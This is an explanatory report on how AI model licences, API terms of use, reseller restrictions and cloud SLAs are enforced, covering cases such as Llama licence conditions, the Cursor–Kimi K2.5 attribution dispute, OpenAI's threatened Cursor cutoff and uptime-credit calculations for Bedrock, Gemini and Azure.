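In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open source licence as conditions. Another appeals court ruled in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Meta's ban on removing safety measures concerns adaptation, so it has a reasonable chance of counting as a condition. The ban on fraud concerns how people use the finished model and looks more like a covenant. Meta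 might therefore win a copyright case over the fraudster's fine-tuning but lose one over the scam letters.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a copyright when the owner uses it to suppress competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court held that a software company had misused its copyright by forbidding a licensee to compete for 99 years. A court could object for the same reason to the former ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models.

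### Trade secrecy

Trade-secret law protects information without requiring an author or any creativity. Under US federal law, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not generally know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. The weights of a closed model such as Claude fit this description well.

A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection, because it is no longer trying to keep them secret and anyone can obtain them lawfully. A licence clause cannot restore secrecy while the files are free to download.

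It is harder to tell whether weights are still a trade secret after a limited release. Meta at first gave Llama only to researchers who had applied for it, but copies were circulating publicly within weeks. A developer that shares weights under a promise of confidentiality can probably still claim a trade secret, and it could sue a recipient who leaked them. It might also have a claim against someone who took the files knowing that they had leaked. As copies spread, the weights become generally known, and the developer no longer has a secret to enforce against later downloaders. A developer that wants trade-secret protection for weights on a customer's machine therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to encrypt them.

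### Agreeing to the terms

A developer without copyright or a trade secret in its model weights can still ask people to agree to a contract. A contract can cover material that nobody owns, but it binds only people who have agreed to it. A bare copyright licence, by contrast, is a one-sided permission that takes effect without anyone accepting it, and its limits apply to everyone because copyright does.

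Developers usually obtain this agreement with a click. People who download Llama models from Meta's official pages must first accept the licence on screen. Such agreements are called clickwrap, and US courts generally enforce them. Courts are more sceptical of browsewrap, where a website merely links to its terms and treats continued use as consent. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had linked at the bottom of its pages.

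Llama 4's licence treats any use of the model as acceptance. Meta may be able to enforce the licence against a company that has it on file and keeps using the model. Meta is unlikely to be able to enforce it against the fraudster, who got the weights from a file-sharing site with no terms attached. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly upload models again with the licence changed or removed. Whoever uploaded the stripped copy may have breached Meta's licence, but the fraudster never agreed to it. If copyright did cover weights, the missing licence would make the fraudster's position worse, because nobody would have given permission to copy them.

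People who clicked to accept a licence may have another defence in the United States. The Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The appeals courts disagree about how far this pre-emption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one of them held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so the Act overrides almost no contracts. Many courts have followed that decision.

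Another appeals court reached the opposite result in 2022. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own copyright in the lyrics, and the court rejected the contract claim as an attempt to control copying, which the Copyright Act alone governs. Henderson and Lemley explain that pre-emption can also cover material that copyright leaves unprotected. Otherwise a company could use a contract to claim control that Congress decided nobody should have.

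Pre-emption is more likely for some terms than others. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to reject bans on competition most readily and think some narrow responsible-use terms may survive. A promise to pay also makes pre-emption less likely. In a 2024 case about copying data from the social network X, Judge William Alsup held that copyright law pre-empted the site's standard terms but said he was not concerned with negotiated contracts between sophisticated parties. Moonshot's separate agreements with hosts would therefore be much less likely to be pre-empted than the free licence that requires them.

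### Why a use policy conflicts with Apache 2.0

Some developers release models under a standard open source licence and publish a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website. Chae and colleagues found that neither the licence terms nor the model cards (the models' description pages) mention the policy, so a hospital could read everything that came with a Qwen model and never learn of the restrictions.

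The hospital would have a good defence even if it had seen them. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants everyone an irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce, adapt and distribute the work. Section 4 lists the conditions for passing on copies, and none concerns the purpose of use. By restricting use in a separate policy, the developer tries to withdraw part of the permission it has already granted.

A developer could ask each downloader for a separate promise to follow the policy. The promise might bind that person, but they could still pass the weights under Apache 2.0 to someone who had made no such promise.

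Restrictions that are meant to follow the model have to be in the licence itself, as they are in Meta's licence and the Responsible AI Licences. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 that does this. It would cover other rights as well as copyright, mention models and outputs explicitly, and attach the use policy as an exhibit. This would remove the contradiction, but to enforce the licence the developer would still need copyright in the weights or the downloader's agreement.

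### How often the terms travel with the model

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. This count excludes Qwen's policy because the models' own documents do not refer to it. Another 15% had no explicit licence. The developers of most of these models have therefore not forbidden misuse in a form that a court could enforce. The snapshot predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but also Google's move to Apache 2.0 for Gemma.

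The paperwork is often incomplete even for permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited how licences pass from datasets to models and then to applications. They began with the 1.9 million models listed on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that had attracted some interest, named their training data and appeared in the code of at least one application on GitHub. The resulting sample had 6,664 models, 3,338 datasets and 28,516 applications.

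They then selected the chains in which the dataset, the model and the application were all labelled with a permissive software licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). A scanning tool searched each project's files for the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

| Permissively labelled projects | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
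| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

So 95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence that their label named. Even among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations, only seven had both documents. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the two websites encourage different habits. Programmers on GitHub are used to adding a licence file, whereas Hugging Face lets publishers select a licence as a label on the model's page.

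Jewitt and colleagues also traced the few models that had both documents to the applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 such links, or 5.75%. The model kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links from properly documented datasets to models.

The figure for applications probably overstates the number of breaches. The audit identified applications by lines of code that load a model by name, and such code can fetch the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. The MIT and Apache notice duties apply to copies, and an application that does not contain the weights does not pass on a copy. The scan also looked for the exact wording of each notice, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

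Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing licence text can return a work to ordinary copyright, under which only the owner may use it. That risk seems small for the hospital. A developer that labelled its model "MIT" would have trouble suing people who relied on the label, and it might not own any copyright in the weights.

Missing licence text matters more when the licence contains real restrictions, because a court will ask whether the user had notice of them. The audit covered only permissive licences, so it does not measure how often a policy like Meta's gets lost. But Meta relies on the same website and publishing habits to pass its terms from one user to the next. Cooley advises companies to check the licensing history of weights they obtain through an intermediary.

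### Noticing a breach: Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A developer that has published its weights sees none of the traffic, so it may learn of a breach only by chance.

In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a coding editor, released a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer called Fynn inspected the service's responses within hours of the launch and found an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with revealing the connection.

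Kimi K2.5's licence, like Kimi K2's, had a display duty that applied above $20 million in monthly revenue. Financial Express put Cursor's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is over eight times the threshold. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible breach.

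Cursor could have argued that Composer 2 was no longer Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished one. The licence also covers "derivative works", but under copyright law, where the term comes from, a derivative work must normally be substantially similar to the original. It is unclear how a court would compare two sets of weights, and Cursor's further training, which used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot's, might be enough to make them look quite different.

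The dispute ended before anyone had to answer that question. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A separate agreement can replace the public licence's terms, but Moonshot did not say whether this one released Cursor from the duty to display the name. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss" and promised to name the base model for Cursor's next model.

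Cursor continued to use the model. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In November Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026).

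The case is only modest evidence that licences can be enforced. Public criticism drew an admission from Cursor, a prominent company with a reputation to protect, without a court ruling. But the breach, if there was one, came to light because Cursor had left a name in its software that hinted at the model's origin. A more careful company could have changed the name, and Moonshot would then have needed technical evidence to trace the model.

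### What a court could order

Courts have awarded money for breaches of open source licences. In 2024 a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages to the software firm Entr'ouvert for breaching the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified software to share its source code. However, copyright clearly covers code, and Orange was easy to find and able to pay.

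Claims over weights would be harder to bring. US law requires the owner of an American work to apply for copyright registration before suing, and the Copyright Office refuses to register purely machine-made material. In a contract claim, the developer usually has to prove its losses. Moonshot could point to the revenue share a host should have paid. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to prove how much it lost when someone used the model for fraud.

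A court order also cannot recall the weights. When unofficial copies of the first Llama appeared in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, which are formal requests under US copyright law for a website to remove infringing material. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Ending a user's licence also leaves them with working files.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite clear opportunities. The licences of open image generators almost always prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, yet many people have used the models to make them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites offering such images. The city relied on California's unfair-competition law, so it needed neither copyright in a model nor a contract with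 the model's users.

Henderson and Lemley infer that developers doubt they would win, since large companies could afford to sue. Developers may also avoid suing because a lawsuit would draw attention to the misuse, and because a defeat would establish that the licence cannot be enforced, which might be worse than leaving the matter uncertain.

A developer's chance of enforcing a licence depends heavily on who breaks it. The table covers the case where copyright does not protect weights, so the developer has to rely on a contract.

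| Breach | Has the person agreed to the terms? | Will the developer notice? | What could a court usefully order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital accepts Llama 4's licence with a click, then removes the safety measures for internal use | Yes | Probably not, unless someone on the staff reports it | An order to stop, with little or no money |
| A large host sells Kimi K3 without Moonshot's agreement | Probably, if it knew the terms when it started | Yes, because it advertises the service | Payment of the lost fees and an order to stop |
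| A coding company hides the model behind its product | Probably, if it knew the terms when it started | Perhaps, through a leaked name or technical tests | An order to display the name |
| A fraudster uses a copy of Llama 4 that came without its licence | No | Perhaps, but victims rarely know which model wrote a letter | Almost nothing, even if the fraudster can be found |

A licence is easiest to enforce against the company hosting the model, which helps to explain why Moonshot and Z.ai wrote their strictest clauses for companies that sell access to models. Fraud is a crime regardless of the licence, so a prosecutor can act against the fraudster without Meta's help.

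## Terms of use for models reached through an API

A company that uses a model through an API gets a key instead of a copy of the weights. The key is a secret string of characters that identifies the company's account, and the company's software sends it with every request. Terms of use are the contract that governs this access. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's current API agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. In the wording ConductAtlas quotes, the customer "obtains only a limited right to use the Services", and gets no ownership.

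Terms of use are much easier to enforce than a weights licence. Meta could not reach the fraudster with a stray copy of Llama 4, but a fraudster who uses an API has to accept the terms to get a key, and his requests pass through machines where the developer or host can look for misuse. The developer can close his account without going to court or relying on copyright in the weights. He then loses access to the model, though he may open another account under a false name.

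This arrangement can harm honest customers. A hospital that relies on an API, unlike one with its own copy of the weights, loses its summaries as soon as the developer closes its account, even if the developer does so by mistake.

### Who owns the outputs

OpenAI assigns to the customer all the rights it holds, "if any", in the model's outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic does the same and, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, promises not to train models on business customers' content. In 2025, Google's Gemini API terms included a promise not to claim ownership of generated content.

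The words "if any" matter because a machine-written summary may have no human author, and so no copyright. The hospital can be confident that OpenAI will not claim its discharge letters, but it may have no right to stop a stranger from copying them. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the current agreement has replaced, also warned that other customers might receive similar answers, which the assignment did not cover.

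A model's output can also copy someone else's work. OpenAI's *Service Terms* protect API customers against claims that an output infringes a third party's intellectual property. The protection does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was infringing, or ignored the filters and safety features OpenAI provides. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict, so the hospital's lawyers need to read both.

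### The ban on competing

OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API had a similar ban on developing competing models. Anthropic's broader clause bars customers from accessing its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, and from reselling the services without its express approval. Anthropic uses the same wording in its terms for schools.

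OpenAI's clause does not stop the coding-app company in the licence comparison from building its app on OpenAI's models. OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex, but the clause still allows the app because it is not a model. Under Anthropic's clause, the app could count as a product that competes with Claude Code. Many coding tools run on Claude, so Anthropic must either have approved them or interpret its clause more narrowly than the wording suggests. A small firm without a negotiated contract has to trust that this will continue.

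OpenAI's ban has a "Permitted Exception", and its earlier terms listed two. A customer could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, or to train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, as long as it did not distribute or sell that model. The hospital could therefore have trained a small program to sort incoming letters by urgency, but the exception would not have let it sell the program to other hospitals. It is less clear whether the hospital could have trained its own summarising model on outputs and cancelled its OpenAI account. The hospital would not be selling anything in competition with OpenAI, but OpenAI would lose a customer to a model trained on its outputs.

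Henderson and Lemley expected courts to be especially sceptical of bans on competition. This matters less to an API developer than to the publisher of a weights licence, because the developer can close a customer's account, and it is then up to the customer to sue. The ban still binds only the people who accepted it. If the hospital publishes its summaries, a rival developer that has never had an OpenAI account can train on them without breaching any contract with OpenAI. A rival can also open large numbers of accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

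### Forbidden uses

Each developer's contract also binds customers to its usage policy. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's policy requires qualified human oversight in high-risk areas such as healthcare, credit, employment and housing before the model's recommendations reach the people they affect. The hospital meets this requirement if a doctor checks each summary before anyone acts on it, but probably not if it sends summaries straight to patients overnight.

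A hospital may need the developer's consent to process patient records through an API. OpenAI's earlier terms forbade customers to send health information protected by US privacy law until they had signed a healthcare addendum. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API went further and excluded use in clinical practice, which arguably covered summaries that doctors use to treat patients. A hospital with the weights of an MIT-licensed model still has to obey privacy law, but it doesn't need the developer's consent.

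A developer can change its usage policy while a customer is using the model. ConductAtlas has captured five versions of Anthropic's policy and detected the latest change in October 2026. In contrast, someone who has downloaded weights under the MIT licence keeps the terms that came with that copy.

### Excluded countries and owners

Developers offer their APIs only in listed countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not list mainland China. OpenAI's earlier terms also prohibited use "in or for the benefit of" any country under a US embargo or any person under US trade restrictions. The phrase "for the benefit of" could cover a customer in a permitted country that passes results on to such a country or person.

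In September 2025, Anthropic began barring companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies themselves operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned by them, directly or indirectly. A private clinic in Singapore that is 60% Chinese-owned therefore cannot use Claude. With a 40% Chinese stake, the clinic would be barred only if the stake gave its owner control.

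A developer that offers its model through an API can block requests and refuse accounts, whereas Meta cannot stop a company in Lyon from downloading Llama 4. Whether a customer is excluded may still depend on which company sells the access. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said its customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure.

### Suspension and notice

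OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, the customer has broken the agreement or a policy, or doing so is necessary to prevent harm. Its earlier terms promised "reasonable efforts" to first notify the customer and offer a chance to fix the problem, which allowed OpenAI to act at once when waiting seemed dangerous.

Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct. According to ConductAtlas (2026), these include a material increase in the cost of providing the service and a supplier cutting off something Anthropic needs to provide it. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, including lost data and lost profits.

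OpenAI caps its liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that spends $5,000 a month could recover at most about $60,000, which might not cover the extra staff it needs to write summaries by hand. Unless the law provides otherwise, the contract also makes fees non-refundable and bars customers from cancelling minimum spending commitments.

### When a cloud company sells the access

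A customer that buys access to a model through a cloud company deals with at least two businesses, and it can be hard to tell which one runs the model. Anthropic offers Claude to AWS customers through two services that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude Platform on AWS, although customers log in and pay through AWS. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock, the other service.

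| | Anthropic's own API | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Where prompts go | Anthropic's systems | Outside the AWS boundary | Inside the AWS boundary, unless the model's terms require sharing |
| Who handles login and billing | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| New Claude features | Immediately | Same day | A narrower set |

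A hospital that has approved AWS to process its patient data could easily send records to Anthropic, which it has not approved, by choosing the Claude Platform on AWS by mistake. Using Bedrock avoids this for most models, but the launch terms of Claude Fable 5 required AWS to share prompts with Anthropic. The hospital therefore has to check the terms of both the model and the cloud service.

Buying through AWS also means that two companies can cut off the hospital's access. AWS could lock the hospital's account on the Claude Platform while Anthropic's service was running normally, and Anthropic can withdraw a model from Bedrock that AWS could still run.

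If the hospital buys summarising software from a vendor that uses OpenAI's API, it may have no contract with OpenAI. The vendor must not permit its users to break OpenAI's restrictions, so it needs its own terms with the hospital. OpenAI can suspend the vendor over another customer's misuse, and the hospital then loses the software despite doing nothing wrong. OpenAI's earlier terms also allowed it to suspend a single end user, which would be fairer if OpenAI could tell the vendor's customers apart.

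### A ban on using downloadable weights

A reseller can impose restrictions that the developer's public licence does not contain. Databricks, a data and AI company, hosts models from Moonshot's Kimi family and forbids its customers and their users to use these models, or their outputs, to build or train anything that "competes with the Kimi Models". It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Moonshot's own licences for Kimi K2 and K3, whose weights anyone can download, include display requirements and a rule for hosts but do not ban training competing models.

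The Databricks ban does not bind a person who downloads the weights from Hugging Face and has no Databricks account, because that person has not agreed to Databricks' terms. The licence that comes with the files permits the training. For example, Kimi K2.5's public licence allowed Cursor to turn the model into Composer 2, subject to the display requirement. A company that tried to make a rival coding model from the copy on Databricks would breach Databricks' terms.

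Databricks limits its terms to use of "Moonshot models offered through Databricks", so a company with a Databricks account may probably still download the weights and train a rival model on the downloaded copy's output. It would be hard to prove which copy produced a given set of training examples, since both can give the same answers. The ban on training rivals mainly affects companies that lack the hardware to run a model of this size themselves, or that don't realise the public licence is more generous.

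### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor shows how a developer can use its power to withdraw access. Cursor offered programmers a choice of models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy Cursor, and the $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

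Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could cancel Cursor's custom contract for a limited time after a change of owner. That window was probably 90 days, because OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed and the proposed date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models until 12 November but receive no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

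OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, which now owns Twitter and xAI, would comply with its terms, because after Musk bought Twitter, it broke its contract with OpenAI, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could keep using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, or through Azure or Bedrock. The cutoff would therefore have ended Cursor's contract but left the models available in its product.

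On 12 November OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it, without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections on the use of models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams, but the companies have not explained what changed.

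### Misuse or competition

Developers have a good argument for keeping the power to cut customers off. Closing an account does not undo the harm once a customer has used outputs to train a rival model or break into a computer, and a court case would take years, so the developer has to be able to act on suspicion. OpenAI also argued that more capable models gave it a "new level of accountability" for how people use them. SpaceX's record was relevant evidence, since a company that has already trained on a supplier's outputs without permission may do it again.

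Developers can also use the same power against competitors. The analyst firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI's decision turned model access into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Cursor had also helped to train SpaceX's Grok models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. OpenAI was therefore deciding whether to supply a company that competed with it in both coding tools and models.

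Anthropic, like OpenAI, has done this. In June 2025 it withdrew most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, another coding tool, with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. His reason was commercial, and he didn't need to allege misuse.

The evidence on OpenAI's motives is mixed. Letting developers use their own keys would have been a strange way to harm Cursor. It would also have been a weak safeguard, because the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled, although OpenAI would at least have had a contract with each developer. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect its purchase. The threat to withdraw access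 may simply have been a way to get a stricter contract.

A narrower power to suspend access would address some of the objections. A contract could allow immediate suspension only on specific evidence of harm, and require long notice when the reason is a change of owner. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a hospital that clicks to accept the standard contract cannot. The hospital could lose access even though it doesn't compete with any AI developer, because a rival of the developer could buy the hospital's software vendor. Before signing, the hospital can ask whether the software also works with another developer's models or with the hospital's own API key.

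## What uptime and speed guarantees cover

A hospital that pays its bills and obeys the usage policy can still lose its summaries if the service breaks down. An SLA then gives the hospital a claim, but the size of the claim depends on how the host defines a failure, so two hosts that both promise 99.9% uptime can treat the same outage differently.

### The parts of an SLA

The objective is the level of performance that the host promises, such as 99.9% uptime. The measurement period is the time over which the host calculates its performance, usually a month. If the host misses the objective, it owes a service credit. An exclusion is a cause of failure that the host leaves out of the calculation.

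In its simplest form, uptime is the share of minutes in a period without failure. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of failure, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours, and 95% allows 36 hours. The length of the period also matters, because a host that promised 99.9% over a whole year could be down for almost nine hours on a single day and still meet its objective.

A company can also announce a target without promising a remedy for missing it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a tier that "targets 99.5% uptime" for customers who pay in advance for capacity. AWS's *Capacity and Performance* describes a Standard tier, which has an SLA, and a cheaper tier called Flex, which doesn't. Two hospitals that send the same prompt to the same model on different tiers can therefore have different rights if the service fails.

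### Three ways to calculate uptime

The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits AWS to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available 99.9% of the time in each region. AWS calculates the share of a customer's requests that succeed in each five-minute interval, then averages those shares over the month. Intervals with no requests count as 100% available.

Google promises 99.5% uptime for its Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026. Google calculates uptime by counting minutes of downtime rather than averaging error rates. A minute counts as downtime if more than 5% of requests return a server error and the problem lasts at least five minutes in a row.

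Google's uptime guarantee falls to 95% for models that it designates for "shorter availability". The 19 May version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* had no such exception and guaranteed 99.5%. Within six weeks, Google had increased the permitted downtime for those models from 3.6 hours a month to 36.

Microsoft's *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services* (2025) covers OpenAI's models under the name Azure AI Foundry Models. Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime, based on the average error rate across every minute of the period, and counts a minute without requests as error-free. It also promises not to change the terms during a customer's initial subscription, and to give 90 days' notice of changes that hurt customers.

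| | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini on Google Cloud | Azure AI Foundry Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promised | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 99.9% |
| Measured for | Each account and region | Each project | Each Foundry resource, which belongs to one region |
| How failures count | Share of failed requests, averaged over five-minute intervals | Whole minutes with more than 5% errors, in runs of five or more | Share of failed requests, averaged over minutes |
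| Credit on the monthly bill | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% |
| Deadline for claims | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | 30 days after the customer becomes eligible | 60 days after the incident |
| Speed promise | None | Reserved capacity, Gemini 2.5 models only | Reserved capacity, for models with a published target |

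AWS calculates uptime across all the models that an account uses in a region. If the hospital sends 90% of its requests to one model and 10% to another, and the second fails completely for five hours, AWS counts the equivalent of half an hour of failure. Uptime is then 99.93%, so AWS owes nothing, even if the second model was the only one that the emergency department used.

### A one-hour outage

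Whether an outage breaks a 99.9% uptime guarantee can depend on how the host calculates uptime. If a service fails completely for 60 minutes in a 30-day month, its uptime measured by the clock is 99.86%, which breaks the guarantee. But if the outage happens at night, in an hour that normally carries 0.02% of the month's traffic, 99.98% of the month's requests still succeed, so a host that counts requests has kept the guarantee.

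Measuring uptime by requests rather than by the clock helps the customer when an outage comes at a busy time. An average hour carries about 0.14% of a month's traffic. If an hour on Monday morning carries 1%, an outage lasting that whole hour lowers uptime to 99% by requests but only to 99.86% by the clock.

AWS, Google and Microsoft all use time in some form to calculate uptime. However, AWS and Microsoft count periods without requests as fully available, so most of a night-time outage may not count for a customer with little traffic at those hours. If the hospital sent requests in only four of the twelve five-minute intervals during the outage, AWS would calculate 99.95% uptime and owe nothing.

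The next table compares four failures to which no exclusion applies. The customer pays $100,000 a month for the affected service and sends requests at a steady rate, day and night.

| Failure | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini at 99.5% | Azure AI Foundry Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests fail for one hour | 99.86%, $10,000 | 99.86%, no credit | 99.86%, $10,000 |
| One request in 10 fails for five hours | 99.93%, no credit | 99.31%, $10,000 | 99.93%, no credit |
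| One request in 25 fails all month | 96%, $25,000 | 100%, no credit | 96%, $25,000 |
| All requests fail for 40 hours | 94.4%, $100,000 | 94.4%, $50,000 | 94.4%, $25,000 |

Google's method is better for customers in a partial failure that exceeds the 5% threshold, because every such minute counts in full as downtime. Below the threshold, a service could fail one request in 25 all month and still have 100% uptime. For pay-as-you-go customers, Microsoft measures uptime over the 30 days up to and including the first day of the incident, so they could receive less than the table shows for a failure that lasts several days.

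### Errors that do not count

AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns "a 500 error code", the standard code for an internal server error. Google counts all codes from 500 to 599. Neither counts code 429, although a doctor waiting for a summary would see the same failure. A server returns 429 when a customer has sent too many requests or the service has run out of capacity.

Google had an outage of this kind on 27 February 2026. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), a copy of Google's incident report on a status-monitoring site, Gemini requests failed at increased rates for 118 minutes. Customers who paid as they went mostly received 429 errors, which would not have counted as downtime under the formula Google published in June. Customers with reserved capacity received 503 errors, which do count, but they would not have received a credit either, because even 118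 minutes of downtime in February leaves uptime at 99.7%.

Excluding 429 errors is reasonable when a customer exceeds a limit it agreed to, since it could otherwise flood the service and then claim a credit. The exclusion is harder to defend when the host has sold more capacity than it has. Google excludes errors that result from "quotas applied by the system", and Microsoft excludes attempts to exceed prescribed quotas.

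All three companies exclude faults in the customer's own equipment or software, as well as causes outside the company's reasonable control. Microsoft's examples of such causes include natural disasters, war and government action. AWS also excludes failures that result from AWS suspending the customer, so the hospital in the previous section whose account is closed by mistake could not use the SLA to claim for the lost days.

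AWS has one exclusion specific to models, for failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". If a defect in the developer's software makes the model crash repeatedly, AWS can argue that it owes nothing, and the hospital has no contract with the developer under which to complain.

Microsoft's guarantee covers only "Azure Direct Models", the ones it sells directly, and excludes previews and the Developer tier. Google excludes requests that use its search engine to ground an answer. None of the three formulas counts a wrong answer as an error if it arrives normally.

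### Claims and losses

Customers must claim credits from the host. A claim to AWS must have "SLA Credit Request" in its subject line and list the date, time and availability of every five-minute interval that was below 100%, with the customer's own logs as proof. Google also asks for log files. A hospital that keeps no record of its failed requests therefore has no practical way to claim. It does not need to store patient data for a claim, because AWS asks customers to remove confidential information from the logs.

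Microsoft asks claimants for a detailed description of the incident, its duration and the affected resources. *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts for customers, warns that a claim is likely to fail if the customer did not open a support case during the outage. The consultancy profits from making these contracts look difficult, but opening a support case takes little effort.

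Credits are much smaller than most business losses from outages. Suppose a group of hospitals pays $100,000 a month, and a one-hour outage forces 600 doctors to spend 20 extra minutes each writing summaries by hand. At $120 an hour, the lost time costs $24,000. AWS or Microsoft would credit $10,000, and Google would credit nothing. If the outage lasted eight hours and the cost grew in proportion, the group would lose $192,000 and each host would credit $25,000.

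Losses can be far greater in other industries. Exame's *Claude fora do ar?* (2025), a Brazilian news report about a failure at the internet company Cloudflare, puts the possible cost of such interruptions at $9,000 a minute. Exame does not give a source for the figure, which would be far too high for most firms.

Still, the $10,000 credit for the lost hour is 72 times the $139 this customer pays for an average hour. A host that had to cover every customer's losses would have to charge much more or refuse customers whose work is valuable. The credit is better understood as a penalty that gives the host a reason to fix its service than as insurance for the customer.

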